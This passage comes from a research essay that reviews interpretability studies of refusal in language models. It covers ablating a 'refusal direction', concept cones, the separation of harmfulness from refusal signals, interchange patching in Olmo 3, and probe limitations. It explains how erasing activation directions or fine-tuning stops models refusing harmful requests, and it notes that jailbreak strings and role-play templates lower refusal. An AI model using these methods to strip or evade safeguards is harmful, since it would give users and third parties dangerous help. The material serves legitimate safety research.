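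The scores fit both the gate reading and the entangled reading, so it's unclear what the edited model lost. Correcting a false premise is a way of not giving users what they asked for, and may therefore use the same machinery as refusal, which would fit the gate reading. But correcting falsehoods is also part of what people mean by honesty, and on the entangled reading the edit damaged that disposition as well as refusal.

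Some of the drop depends on which direction researchers erase. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, six of which Arditi and colleagues hadn't used. Erasing the usual direction, the difference between averages, lowered TruthfulQA scores in all seven, by 3.0 to 8.3 points. They then used optimisation to find directions that stopped refusals when erased, caused them when added, and otherwise changed replies to harmless requests as little as possible. These directions did about as well at stopping refusal, and the TruthfulQA drops shrank by 40% on average, to between 1.8 and 4.4 points.

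So part of the original loss was avoidable, and probably came from erasing a direction that contained more than refusal. The invented gate network had the same problem, since the difference between its two averages included the network's considerations as well as their total. But even with the better directions, the scores fell in all seven models. The remaining loss may reflect something that refusal and truthful answering share, or an imprecision that the search didn't remove.

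Arditi and colleagues had filtered out directions with large side effects, which partly explains the stable exam scores. Results from Wollschläger and colleagues suggest that this filter excludes many candidates. In many of their models, especially in the Qwen2.5 family, most candidate directions had side effects too large for the edit to count as a success. Still, it is remarkable that any direction stops refusal and passes the filter.

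Arditi and colleagues also compared the edited and unedited models' replies to ordinary requests and found them nearly identical. When asked for five foods native to Mexico, both versions of Llama-3 8B began the same list in the same words. This is some evidence that the edit preserves the model's general manner, but neither a list of foods nor an exam would reveal changes in unrelated dispositions, which Fafuła tested for directly.

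### A second way to decline

A system prompt is a standing instruction that a developer places before the user's message. Llama-2's default prompt tells the model to be helpful, respectful and honest, and to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content. Qwen's tells the model only that it is a helpful assistant. Arditi and colleagues tested edited models on another 159 harmful requests, with and without these prompts. The table shows the percentage of requests that produced a harmful completion.

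| Edited model | With default system prompt | Without system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama-2 13B | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | 4.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0 | 79.2 |

With its default prompt, the edited Llama-2 70B gave harmful completions only 4.4% of the time. Anyone who tested it only with that prompt would have concluded that the edit hardly worked.

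This may be the paper's most informative result about modularity. The edit prevents the model from writing anything along the refusal direction, with or without a system prompt, so whatever lowered the figure from 62.9% to 4.4% must have reached the output some other way. At least in Llama-2, the direction is necessary for most of the refusals the model makes without being told to refuse, but not for refusal in general.

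The other route could be a second refusal mechanism that the system prompt switches on. It could also be ordinary instruction-following. The prompt forbids harmful content, and the edited model obeys, just as it would obey an instruction to answer in French. In that case the model must still be able to tell which requests are harmful, or it couldn't apply the instruction. (A model that became unhelpful about everything would also score 4.4%, so the figure doesn't establish this by itself.)

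The difference between the families doesn't seem to come mainly from Llama-2's system prompt mentioning safety when Qwen's doesn't. Arditi and colleagues had expected that it would, but giving Llama-2's prompt to the edited Qwen models only reduced harmful completions from 79.2% to 75.5% in the 7B model and from 84.3% to 78.0% in the 14B model. They also tried 12 variations of the system prompt, including having none, on the 7B model of each family. Harmful completions averaged 30.0% for the edited Llama-2, with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, and 76.7% for the edited Qwen, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points. They suspect that Llama-2 models respond more to system-level instructions generally, particularly on safety, but say that testing this would take a more systematic study.

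This is easy to explain on the gate reading, in which the model still recognizes that the clerk is planning a theft, the edit has blocked one route from that recognition to a refusal, and the system prompt opens another. But the result can also fit the modular-values reading. The edited Llama-2 might have lost its concern about wrongdoing and be following a rule, as a bookkeeper who has stopped caring about theft can still follow a notice that forbids helping thieves. Telling the two readings apart would require testing cases that the system prompt doesn't mention.

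### One direction or several

Arditi and colleagues describe their work as an existence proof. They show that each model they studied has a direction whose removal stops most refusals, but they don't rule out other such directions. If there are others, "the refusal direction" may be an average of several different things, and perhaps only some of them relate to values.

Wollschläger and colleagues found many other directions that control refusal. In Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, they looked for sets of perpendicular directions that each control refusal, chosen so that every direction between them does too. They call the region these directions span a concept cone. A two-dimensional cone is like a slice of pie, in which any arrow that starts at the tip and stays inside the slice controls refusal. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, although the weakest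 directions in a cone became less effective as they added dimensions. Larger models supported cones of more dimensions, possibly because their activation vectors have more entries, which leaves room for more perpendicular directions.

Erasing one direction can stop refusal even when a model has a second, perpendicular refusal direction, partly because erasing the first can weaken the second. Perpendicular directions don't interfere with each other within a single vector, but later layers compute new values from old ones. Suppose a vector has the value 1 along direction A and 4 along direction B, and the next layer adds the B value to the A value, making it 5. If someone erases B before that layer, the A value stays at 1. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this kind of dependence in real models, where erasing either of two perpendicular refusal directions weakened the other in later layers.

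Wollschläger and colleagues therefore set a stricter test, called representational independence. Two directions pass if erasing either one leaves the other just as strongly expressed at every layer checked. Several directions came close enough to passing to count as independent. Erasing each new one stopped fewer refusals than erasing the one before, but still many more than erasing a random direction. In Gemma 2 2B, erasing several of them together stopped more refusals than erasing one, and erasing four or more together stopped more than erasing the usual direction. They conclude that several independent mechanisms drive refusal.

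That may be too strong, because several independent inputs to a single mechanism would produce the same results. The invented gate network adds up scores for loss, illegality and deceit and declines if the total exceeds 1. A request for help padding an expense claim might score 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, for a total of 1.2. Erasing any one of these scores brings the total below 1, so the network helps. The embezzling clerk's request scores 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7. Erasing one score leaves at least 1.5, so the network still declines, but erasing any two leaves at most 0.9, and it helps. An experimenter would find three independent directions, and that erasing any one stops some refusals and erasing more stops more, even though the network has only one gate.

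Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that they optimised all the directions towards the same target replies, so the directions may be less distinct than they could have been. An optimiser could also find a direction that matters only when someone manipulates it directly. To check, they constructed strings of text that reduced the activation along one of the independent directions, and these strings got the model to comply 36% of the time. Text can therefore change the activation along this direction, but it is less clear how much the model relies on the direction for ordinary requests, since the strings also came from a search.

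### Refusals that have nothing to do with harm

Models decline requests for many reasons besides harm. If a user asks a chat model to check an attached spreadsheet but forgets to attach it, the model will decline, and nobody would think this expresses a value. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 categories of refusal in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some categories concerned harm, such as hate speech and help with crime. Others covered requests that were incomplete, exceeded the model's abilities or assumed it had a body, and one covered harmless requests that models refuse by mistake.

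They computed a separate direction for each category and compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Typical values were between 0.4 and 0.6, and several pairs were close to perpendicular, so by this measure there is clearly more than one refusal direction. The directions for the safety categories were more similar to one another than to the rest.

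When Joad and colleagues added the directions, however, the behavioural effects were much the same. Refusals of both harmful and harmless requests rose. In Llama-3 8B, 10 of the 11 directions raised the refusal rate to at least 88% for harmful requests and 85% for harmless ones. Some of this similarity is a ceiling effect, because refusal rates can't differ much between directions that make a model refuse nearly everything. But they report the same trade-off at weaker strengths, though the non-safety directions took effect somewhat more gradually.

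The directions did change how the models refused. Adding the direction for requests that assume the model has a body produced replies emphasising that it isn't human. The direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, and the safety directions produced talk of harm and illegality. This helps explain the yoga reply, since the explanation a steered model gives seems to depend on which refusals the researchers averaged.

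Their ablation results are harder to interpret. Joad and colleagues report that erasing the main safety direction made safety refusals collapse but left refusal rates of roughly 30% to 50% in the categories about missing information and missing abilities, so those refusals evidently rely on something else. But on a pooled test, erasing the same direction turned only 12.5% of refusals into answers in Qwen 7B, 14.1% in Llama-3 8B and 1.8% in Gemma 2 9B. If safety refusals had collapsed, these figures should have been much higher, unless the pool contained few safety refusals. The Llama figure is also far below what Arditi and colleagues achieved in the same model, so how researchers estimate and test a direction must matter a lot.

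Joad and colleagues computed a single direction from a mixture of all 11 categories. Erasing it turned 87.1% of refusals into answers in Qwen, 69.5% in Llama and 81.1% in Gemma. The original claim therefore partly holds, because one direction still accounts for most refusals, including those that have nothing to do with harm.

A direction that helps to produce both "I won't help you embezzle" and "you forgot the attachment" is unlikely to be a concern not to assist wrongdoing, which is evidence against the modular-values reading. It looks more like a general tendency to decline, roughly as the gate reading predicts. The modular-values reading could still be right if the direction were an average of a moral component and several others, so that erasing it weakened them all.

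Joad and colleagues analyzed the directions from two of the models with sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. They found a core of features shared by many kinds of refusal and a long tail of features specific to one or a few kinds. They labeled the shared features with help from a language model, and many of the labels concerned harm, such as "illicit content". But several features got a label about harm when the examples came from one dataset and a label about missing abilities when they came from another. The core could therefore represent either harm or declining, and labels of this kind can't distinguish between the two.

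The mechanism can also be described without directions. In experiments reported in *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026), researchers suppressed 0.1% of the activations inside the feed-forward layers of eight Llama and Qwen models. Refusals fell by more than half in six of them. In Qwen2.5 7B they fell from 87% to 2%, but in Qwen2.5 3B only from 90% to 58%. The paper calls the suppressed set a "refusal gate" because the edited models still wrote coherent, useful replies. That evidence is too weak to support the label, since a model that had lost a value would also write coherent replies. It's also unclear how much the Llama models complied, because their refusal rates fell by 37 to 68 percentage points but a separate rating of how harmful their replies were rose by only 6% on average.

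Young notes that even if a model represents refusal in many dimensions, an edit may not have to remove many directions. The two sides of this dispute are partly answering different questions. Arditi and colleagues asked whether removing one direction is enough to turn refusal off, and found that it mostly is, while work by Wollschläger, Joad and their colleagues examined whether refusal has internal structure and found that it does.

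### What else the direction contains

Harmful requests usually differ from harmless ones in topic as well as harmfulness. If the harmful examples concern hacking and fraud and the harmless ones concern cooking and travel, the difference between their average activations will include the difference in topic. Matching the topics, for instance by comparing requests to break into a network with requests to defend one, should cancel that difference and leave a purer refusal direction.

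Petrov (2026), in *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration*, tested whether topic-matched examples could be used to remove refusal. No version of the edit made with them eliminated more than one of the model's ten refusals of harmful test requests. Several versions made with unmatched examples, using the same method on the same model, eliminated all ten.

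Petrov's explanation is that matching cancels most of the difference between the two groups, leaving a vector about a tenth as long, which is too short for the edit to have a noticeable effect. If so, the topic component in the unmatched direction doesn't affect refusal itself and only makes the vector longer.

That explanation doesn't fit the standard edit very well. The projection formula scales the direction to length 1, so (0.06, 0.08, 0) and (6, 8, 0) both become (0.6, 0.8, 0) and have the same effect. If the matched direction were pure refusal, erasing it should remove the whole refusal signal, however small the signal was. Petrov also measured how well each set of directions lined up with the difference between refused and answered requests on the same topic. The matched directions scored 60.2% and the unmatched ones 68.9%, which seems too small a gap to explain why one set worked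 perfectly and the other hardly at all.

Erasing the topic component may itself account for some of the drop in refusals. A request about fraud might look less like one about fraud, which might give the model less reason to refuse. Petrov rejects this explanation, but the experiment doesn't rule it out. The evidence is thin because it comes from ten test requests per version of the edit and one 2-billion-parameter model with an unusual architecture, and Petrov says the finding may not carry over to other models. If it does, and if the topic component matters, some changes in an edited model's behaviour could come from losing information about the request's subject rather than from anything that subject shares with refusal.

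## What a model still recognises after it stops refusing

If the gate reading is right, a model that stops refusing and helps the payroll clerk still represents her plan as harmful. Researchers have looked for a harmfulness signal that persists when refusals stop, and have traced which internal signals refusals depend on. Here, a model "recognises" harm if its activations distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, whether or not that difference influences what the model does.

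### Harmfulness at one position, refusal at another

Zhao and colleagues examined three chat models, Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2 7B, at the last token of the user's message and at the last of the chat markers that follow it. The model has processed the whole request by the end of the user's message, but much of its tendency to refuse seems to form at the markers. Without the markers, refusals of harmful requests fell from 100% to 85.3% in Llama-2, from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2 and from 96% to 58.9% in Llama-3.

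Chat models refuse most harmful requests and accept most harmless ones, so only their mistakes can show whether an activation tracks harmfulness or refusal. For example, Llama-3 refused to explain how to "strangle options", a harmless question about trading, and all three models accepted some harmful requests.

At each layer, Zhao and colleagues averaged the activations of the refused harmful requests and of the accepted harmless ones. They then scored every mistake by which average it resembled more. For an activation *h*, the score is

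*s*(*h*) = cos(*h*, refused harmful average) − cos(*h*, accepted harmless average)

and a positive score puts the request with the refused harmful group. At the end of the message, harmful requests that the model had accepted mostly scored positive, and harmless requests that it had refused mostly scored negative. The activations there grouped requests by harmfulness, whatever the model went on to do. At the last marker the pattern reversed, and requests grouped by whether the model refused them. (In Llama-2 the reversal appeared only in later layers.)

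These averages hide many individual errors. Zhao and colleagues also built a detector that classifies a request as harmful if its end-of-message score, averaged over all layers, is positive. Among harmful requests that the model had accepted, the detector caught 93.9% in Llama-2 but only 59.3% in Llama-3 and 54.6% in Qwen2. The models probably represented some of these requests as harmful and helped anyway, and helped with others because they didn't represent them as harmful. This is less of a problem for claims about ablation, because researchers mostly test an edited model on requests that the unedited one refused.

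Even an unedited model can recognise that a request is harmful and still not refuse it. Zhao and colleagues studied prompts that get round refusal and found that gibberish strings and role-play templates generally lowered the refusal score but sometimes left the harmfulness score high. But in some cases, persuasive rewording also led the model to represent the request as harmless.

### The reply-inversion test

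The difference between the two averages at the end of the message gives a harmfulness direction, and the same subtraction at the last marker gives a refusal direction. The two directions are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama-2. But adding either one to harmless requests makes Llama-3 refuse them, up to 94% of the time with the harmfulness direction and up to 100% with the refusal direction. (The harmfulness direction was much less effective in Llama-2 and Qwen2.) Counting refusals therefore can't show whether the refusal direction changes what the model takes to be harmful.

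The reasons a steered model gives don't settle what it recognises either. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports an experiment that increased the activation of selected groups of internal features in Gemma 2 9B while the model answered harmless questions. One group made it refuse 8 of 50 questions, and in one case it said that learning Spanish is "potentially dangerous". Another group made it deflect 7 of 50, and it answered the Spanish question by saying that a language model can't personally learn anything. Random features induced no refusals in 150 attempts.

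Joad and colleagues got a similar result after rewriting the harmful prompts they used to compute a direction, keeping the topics but requesting things a chat model can't do. Steering with the new direction raised refusals that cited a lack of ability from 6 to 26 out of 50. Mentions of danger in a steered model's output are therefore weak evidence that the model has identified anything as dangerous.

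Zhao and colleagues designed the reply-inversion test to make the two directions predict opposite answers. It works like this:

1. Take a harmless request, such as how to kill the lights in a room.
2. Append a question asking whether the request could cause harm, with the instruction to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise.
3. Check that the unedited model answers "No".
4. Add the harmfulness direction. If it carries harmfulness, the model should now judge the request harmful and switch to "Certainly".
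5. Add the refusal direction instead. If it only produces refusals, the model should keep answering "No".

The test works because of the words chosen. "Certainly" typically starts a compliant reply and "No" typically starts a refusal, so a model that starts to rate the request as more harmful has to answer with the more compliant word. The results for Qwen2 were as follows.

| Edit | Harmless request with the question | Harmful request with the question |
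|---|---|---|
| None | "No" | "Certainly" |
| Add harmfulness direction | Shifts towards "Certainly" | Not the informative case |
| Subtract harmfulness direction | Not the informative case | Shifts towards "No" |
| Add refusal direction | Mostly stays at "No" | Not the informative case |
| Subtract refusal direction | Tends towards "Certainly" | Stays at "Certainly" |

A direction that only made the model say no could not have produced the harmfulness results, because it would have pushed the answers the other way. This is good evidence that the model has a harmfulness signal separate from refusal, and that this signal affects its answers.

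The test is much less informative about what happens to that signal when refusal is removed. Subtracting the refusal direction made the model more likely to say "Certainly", the word for harmful, about harmless requests. It is more likely that the refusal direction directly affects the choice between "No" and "Certainly" than that a model with less refusal in it finds harmless requests harmful, which is hard to believe. If so, the most relevant result is ambiguous. The model still says "Certainly" about a harmful request after the subtraction, but that is both the correct answer and the one the subtraction makes more likely. Repeating the test with "No" as the word for harmful would help.

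The two directions also weren't tested in the same way. Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but they added the refusal direction to the whole prompt because it had almost no effect when added to the request alone. That fits their view that refusal forms at the markers. They also had to word the question differently for different models, since small models sometimes ignored the question and answered the original request.

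Reblitz-Richardson tried the harmfulness half of the test on newer models. In Qwen2.5 14B, adding the harmfulness direction flipped 33% of the judgments. In Llama-3.1 8B, it flipped 23% at first, but in a stricter version with a random-direction control, it flipped none and pushed the answers towards "safe". The causal evidence is stronger for Qwen models than for Llama models, although Zhao and colleagues report consistent results from their own test on Llama-3 8B.

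### Many kinds of harm

The harmfulness signal also varies more across categories of risk than the refusal signal does. Zhao and colleagues computed a separate harmfulness direction for each category in Qwen2. The direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the others. The equivalent figure for refusal directions was 0.89.

The differences also appeared in the model's behaviour. Subtracting the hate category's own direction could make the model answer "No" to every harmful request in that category. Subtracting the direction for political campaigning did so for only 32% of them, and subtracting an average over all categories did so for 52%. The detector also performed poorly on unfamiliar harms. The Qwen2 version scored 39.5% on the hate examples in an OpenAI test set, and 91.9% after Zhao and colleagues added a few relevant examples.

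The invented gate network has the same arrangement, with several distinct considerations feeding one common decision.

### After training a model to comply

Fine-tuning can also stop refusals. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models began to accept harmful requests they had not seen in training, but the harmfulness scores of those requests, measured at the end of the message, barely changed. By this measure, the models still recognised the requests as harmful when they accepted them.

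However, Zhao and colleagues found nearly the same thing for refusal. At the last marker, they subtracted the average for accepted harmless requests from the average for harmful requests that the fine-tuned model now accepted. Adding the resulting direction to harmless requests still made the model refuse often, though slightly less often after training on more examples. So a version of the refusal signal survived in models that no longer refused. This makes the survival of the harmfulness signal less special than it first looks, since an internal signal can persist after it has largely stopped affecting the reply.

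Zhao and colleagues call their work an existence proof that harmfulness can be separated from refusal, but they acknowledge that the two could be intertwined in other ways. They tested only models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

### What Olmo 3's refusals depend on

Reblitz-Richardson also asked how much of a model's representation of a request's morality contributes to its refusal. The main experiment used the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 and 42 pairs of matched requests. The paper's example pairs a request for help embezzling from an employer without getting caught with one for help handling the employer's funds honestly.

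Reblitz-Richardson used interchange patching between the two requests in each pair and measured the effect on two signals at the marker just before the reply. The refusal signal is how far the activation lies along the refusal direction. The judgment signal is how far it lies along a direction that separates activations before an approving moral verdict from those before a disapproving one.

Copying everything gives the full effect of swapping the requests. Copying only the part that lies in some chosen set of directions gives a partial effect. Transfer is the ratio of the two:

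transfer = shift from copying the chosen directions ÷ shift from copying everything

In the first 23 pairs, copying everything moved the refusal signal by 0.0833. Copying only the part in a moral subspace, three directions that separate morally loaded text from neutral text, moved it by 0.0282, while three random directions moved it by only 0.0005. The transfer to refusal was 0.0282 ÷ 0.0833, or about 0.34. For judgment, copying everything produced a shift of 0.0459 and copying only the moral part produced a shift of 0.0237, so the transfer was about 0.52.

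Transfer is a share of the change in an internal signal caused by swapping two requests. It doesn't measure how often the model refuses or how moral its reasons are.

Reblitz-Richardson then ranked moral directions by how much of the difference between moral and neutral text each accounts for, and widened the patch step by step.

| Moral directions copied | Transfer to refusal | Transfer to judgment |
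|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 0.24 | 0.66 |

The effect on the model's moral verdicts keeps growing as more moral directions are patched in, but the effect on refusal stops growing after three. Copying the harmfulness direction alone gave a transfer to refusal of 0.33, and copying all 16 moral directions together did no better. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that Olmo 3's refusal depends on the harmfulness direction and is unaffected by most of the moral content that its verdicts draw on. If the embezzlement request also involves betraying an employer's trust, the betrayal could make the model's verdict harsher without making a refusal any more likely.

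This is the most direct evidence for a thin gate, because it concerns what refusal relied on before anyone removed it. If refusal never drew on most of the model's moral representation, there is no obvious reason why removing refusal would damage that representation.

The label "harm cue" describes only part of the effect. About 76% of what drives the refusal signal in these pairs lies outside the 16 moral directions, and the harmfulness direction alone reproduces only a third of the full shift. Most of the input to refusal is still unidentified, and some of it could be wording or topic, since even closely matched requests use different words.

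The statistical evidence is also weaker than the table suggests. Reblitz-Richardson reports a closely related contrast, the difference between judgment and refusal transfer through the whole moral subspace. The estimate is 0.21, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.39, so the data are compatible with no difference. By the paper's calculation, a clear answer would require about 140 pairs.

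Reblitz-Richardson bases the claim on the plateau instead. The interval for refusal transfer at 16 directions is 0.13 to 0.41, which excludes the judgment figure of 0.66. But this compares a range for refusal with a single estimate for judgment, which is also uncertain. The judgment figures also come from a separate set of pairs, although the main text describes the refusal and judgment figures as readings of the same patches. The second batch of 19 pairs, tested alone, showed a gap in the same direction but was too small to confirm the plateau.

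Another result in the same paper suggests that refusal and judgment are not fully separate in Olmo 3. Erasing the judgment direction at one layer raised refusals of harmful requests from 62% to 74%, while erasing random directions changed none of the decisions. Something along the judgment direction had evidently been reducing refusals. Reblitz-Richardson leaves open whether it was moral judgment or another signal close to the refusal decision. Single-layer edits are imprecise in this model anyway, since erasing the refusal direction in the same way turned 17 refusals into compliance and 33 compliant answers into refusals.

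In the paper's favour, Reblitz-Richardson publicly registered the analysis rules before running the tests and reported the results that don't fit. However, the paper is still a preprint by a single author, and its main causal test covers one model.

### Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS

The result was different in Llama-3.1 8B, where transfer through the moral directions was 0.85 for refusal and 0.79 for judgment, so refusal drew on moral content about as broadly as verdicts did. Transfer through the harmfulness direction alone was 0.59. Reblitz-Richardson also checked whether a richer notion of harm could explain this result. Four harm directions captured about 21% of the moral content driving refusal, slightly less than the 24% captured by four directions for positive and negative sentiment.

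| Model | Transfer to refusal | Transfer to judgment | Harmfulness direction alone, to refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, main test | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Olmo 3 7B, layer 12 | 0.43 | 0.53 | Not reported |
| Llama-3.1 8B, layer 12 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.54 | about 0.66 | 0.38 |

Reblitz-Richardson measured both models at layer 12 because Llama's refusals appear to be determined early, but acknowledges that the exact choice of layer was open. At layer 16 in Llama, adding harmful content still strengthened the refusal signal, but removing that content no longer weakened it. At layer 12, Olmo 3's gap between refusal and judgment is only 0.10, compared with 0.42 in the main test. The contrast between the two models' refusals (0.43 against 0.85) holds up better than the contrast between refusal and judgment inside Olmo 3.

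Qwen2.5 7B falls in between. Its refusal uses more than the single harm cue, but the gap of 0.12 between refusal and judgment is based on only 19 pairs, and its interval (−0.04 to 0.25) includes zero. Reblitz-Richardson calls the case indeterminate.

For GPT-OSS 20B, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it replies, the evidence is only correlational. During the reasoning, its refusal direction has a cosine similarity of 0.49 with the harmfulness direction and 0.13 with moral content unrelated to harm. The refusal and harmfulness directions have a similarity of 0.977 at the end of the instruction, but this means little because both were computed from overlapping examples. Reblitz-Richardson did not run the interchange test on this model because erasing a single direction didn't stop it refusing unless the edit also made its text incoherent.

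GPT-OSS's refusals also depended on the reasoning that came before them. When Reblitz-Richardson inserted reasoning that a harmless request was harmful, the model refused seven times out of seven. Inserting reasoning that a request was harmless turned six of ten refusals into compliance, and five of ten on a repeat. The samples are tiny, but a decision that changes with the preceding reasoning is hard to describe as a reflex triggered by one cue.

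Llama's result is some evidence against the claim that refusal is thin, but not necessarily against the gate reading, since a gate can draw on many considerations, as the invented one did. But if Llama's refusals vary with many kinds of moral content, a direction computed from refused and accepted requests may contain some of that content, and erasing the direction would remove that content along with the gate. Consistent with this, Reblitz-Richardson's weight edit eliminated refusals on a held-out set in Olmo 3 and Qwen but only reduced them from 90% to 47.5% in Llama. However, that edit changed a single layer, and the fuller edit by Arditi and colleagues worked well on the closely related Llama-3 8B.

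The comparison between Olmo 3 and Llama is also a reason to be careful with claims about geometry. Other researchers have found that harm detection and refusal lie along different directions. In a multilingual model, *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) locates harm detection in middle layers that different languages largely share. The change that accompanies a refusal grows towards the late layers and has a cosine similarity of at most 0.10 with the harm direction. Despite the shared detection, the model refuses unevenly across languages. *HARC* (2026) reports that the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama-3.1 8B diverge most in late layers, and it finds a similar structure in five model families.

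These findings fit the gate reading, but they also fit many other arrangements. At the marker before the reply, the directions for refusal and moral judgment have a cosine similarity of 0.10 in Olmo 3 and 0.08 in Llama. The values are similar, yet the interchange test suggests that one model refuses in response to a narrow cue and the other in response to broad moral content. A network can compute a decision from moral content and write the result along a new direction, so nearly perpendicular directions don't show that the decision didn't depend on that content.

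### Why perfect probe accuracy proves little

A simpler way to check whether an edited model still recognises moral content is to train a linear probe on its activations. Reblitz-Richardson did this for Olmo 3, Qwen and Llama, and the probes identified moral content with 100% accuracy before and after the edit. This result appears to show that moral comprehension survives.

*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) shows how easily a probe can reach 100% accuracy. Frank trained probes on nine open models to distinguish 24 questions on topics that the Chinese government censors from 24 matched controls. The probes scored 100% at every layer tested. Probes trained to distinguish food from technology also scored 100%. Frank then randomly shuffled the labels on the political questions, so there was nothing to learn, and the probes for Qwen3 8B still reached 100% on their training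 data from the third layer onwards.

Frank's probes could classify the training examples perfectly whatever the labels meant, because they had 48 points in 4,096 dimensions. If you label three points on a sheet of paper A or B, a straight line can always separate the As from the Bs, as long as the points are not in a row. Similarly, a probe with enough dimensions can separate a set of points however they are labelled.

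Testing a probe on examples it was not trained on removes this problem. With shuffled labels, accuracy fell to chance, about 50%, while the true labels gave 73% to 100% across eight models. Frank also trained probes on five political topics and tested them on a sixth. At the best layer, average accuracy ranged from 93.8% to 100%, so the models seem to represent political sensitivity in general and not just a list of topics.

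A probe's high score on held-out prompts can overstate what a model understands. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) describes a probe for ten categories of harm, trained on more than 10,000 harmful prompts and tested on 982 others. It scored 0.937 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, against 0.497 with shuffled labels. But a probe on the first layer scored 0.903. The network has done very little processing by then, so most of the score probably reflects vocabulary. If so, a probe could keep working in a model that had lost any deeper grasp of why a request was harmful.

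Reblitz-Richardson's moral probes do better than the weakest of Frank's cases, since in Olmo 3 they also carried over from one dataset of moral text to another. But a probe that scores 100% both before and after an edit can't show a modest loss. In Llama, the probes stayed at 100% even though the edit made the model worse at answering moral questions.

A probe can also pick up information that the model doesn't use. In the interchange test, the single direction that best captured the difference between moral and neutral text had no appreciable effect on refusal or judgment. Frank therefore ranks evidence about what a model represents in four levels: whether a signal separates the training examples, whether it generalises to a new category, whether intervening on it changes behaviour, and the specific way behaviour fails under that intervention. The reply-inversion and interchange experiments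 both intervene, so they deserve more weight than the probes.

### Recognising harm and caring about it

The main objection to using this evidence for the gate reading is that recognising harm is not the same as caring about it. On the modular-values reading, ablation removed the model's concern about theft but left its knowledge that theft is harmful, so the harmfulness signal would also survive.

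Language models can recognise a feature of a request without acting on it. Frank found that Yi-1.5 9B represents political sensitivity but refused none of the political questions in English and only 6.2% in Chinese. Reblitz-Richardson found that the unedited Olmo 3 complied with 77% of borderline requests whose moral content it comprehended and 73% of those whose moral content it didn't. Comprehension made almost no difference, and compliance was slightly higher with it than without it.

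Models can even state the harm and still help. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) has a separate category for replies that give usable harmful help while explicitly acknowledging the harm. According to the paper, this label describes the text of the answer and is not evidence of whether the model recognises the harm internally.

One could reply that the harmfulness signal does guide conduct, at least in some models, since strengthening it can make a model refuse harmless requests. Removing refusal blocks one route from that signal to behaviour, but others may remain. This may be why Llama-2 started declining again when a system prompt forbade harmful content. A concern about harm could therefore survive the removal, just as a person who lost the ability to say no could still mind what they were asked to do. But this doesn't show that such a concern did survive, and a model can follow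 a prohibition without one.

The better reply concerns what refusal depended on before the edit. The modular-values reading requires refusal to have expressed a value. A concern about wrongdoing should respond to betrayal and unfairness as well as to the marks of a harmful request, but the refusal signal in Olmo 3 apparently hardly responds to betrayal or unfairness. If that finding holds, the edit removed a response to a narrow cue, and there is little reason to call that response a value. This argument doesn't depend on recognition amounting to caring, so the objection doesn't apply to it.

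This conclusion is only as strong as the interchange experiment, and it doesn't extend to Llama, whose refusals do seem to use broad moral content. It also doesn't show that Olmo 3 has a concern about theft somewhere else. Refusing may have been the only thing the model ever did about harm, in which case it had no values for the edit to remove. To find out, a researcher would have to put the edited model in charge of accounts and see whether it still flags an invoice for goods that never arrived, because more measurements of harm recognition won't settle the question.

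## How training builds the refusal mechanism

Refusal may be easy to remove because language models store values in compact parts, or because the way developers teach refusal happens to produce one. If the first explanation is right, a developer should be able to remove honesty in the same way. If the second is right, there is much less reason to expect that, because developers don't teach honesty as they teach refusal, by having a model open thousands of replies with the same few words. Comparing models before and after training, and models that learned to refuse in different ways, gives some evidence about which explanation is right.

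### Olmo 3 before and after post-training

The published intermediate versions of Olmo 3 let Reblitz-Richardson follow its moral subspace through 25 stages of training. The comparisons use cosine similarity, which for two vectors *a* and *b* is

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a*·*b*) ÷ (length of *a* × length of *b*)

This is the cosine of the angle between them, so two vectors 30 degrees apart score about 0.87.

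Olmo 3's moral subspace formed early. After 1,000 training steps, its similarity to its fully trained form was 0.869, and by the end of pretraining it was 0.999. Supervised fine-tuning then rotated the subspace by about 40 degrees, which lowered the similarity to 0.757. Preference optimization and reinforcement learning barely moved it. The model apparently learned to tell moral from neutral content during pretraining, and post-training rotated that representation rather than replacing it.

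Reblitz-Richardson found that the refusal direction in the finished chat model was nearly perpendicular to a possible precursor in the base model, a direction computed from harmful and harmless requests. Their cosine similarity was 0.155 (95% confidence interval 0.147 to 0.162), an angle of about 81 degrees.

That similarity is weak, but higher than chance would produce. Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space are almost always close to perpendicular, with a typical similarity of 0.012. Real activations spread much further along some directions than others, so a fairer comparison uses random directions with the same uneven spread, and 95% of those scored below 0.070. Estimates from separate halves of the prompts agreed almost perfectly, so measurement noise doesn't explain the low similarity. Over 13 late pretraining checkpoints, the precursor settled into its own final form while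 its similarity to the later refusal direction stayed between 0.139 and 0.155, so it wasn't gradually turning into that direction.

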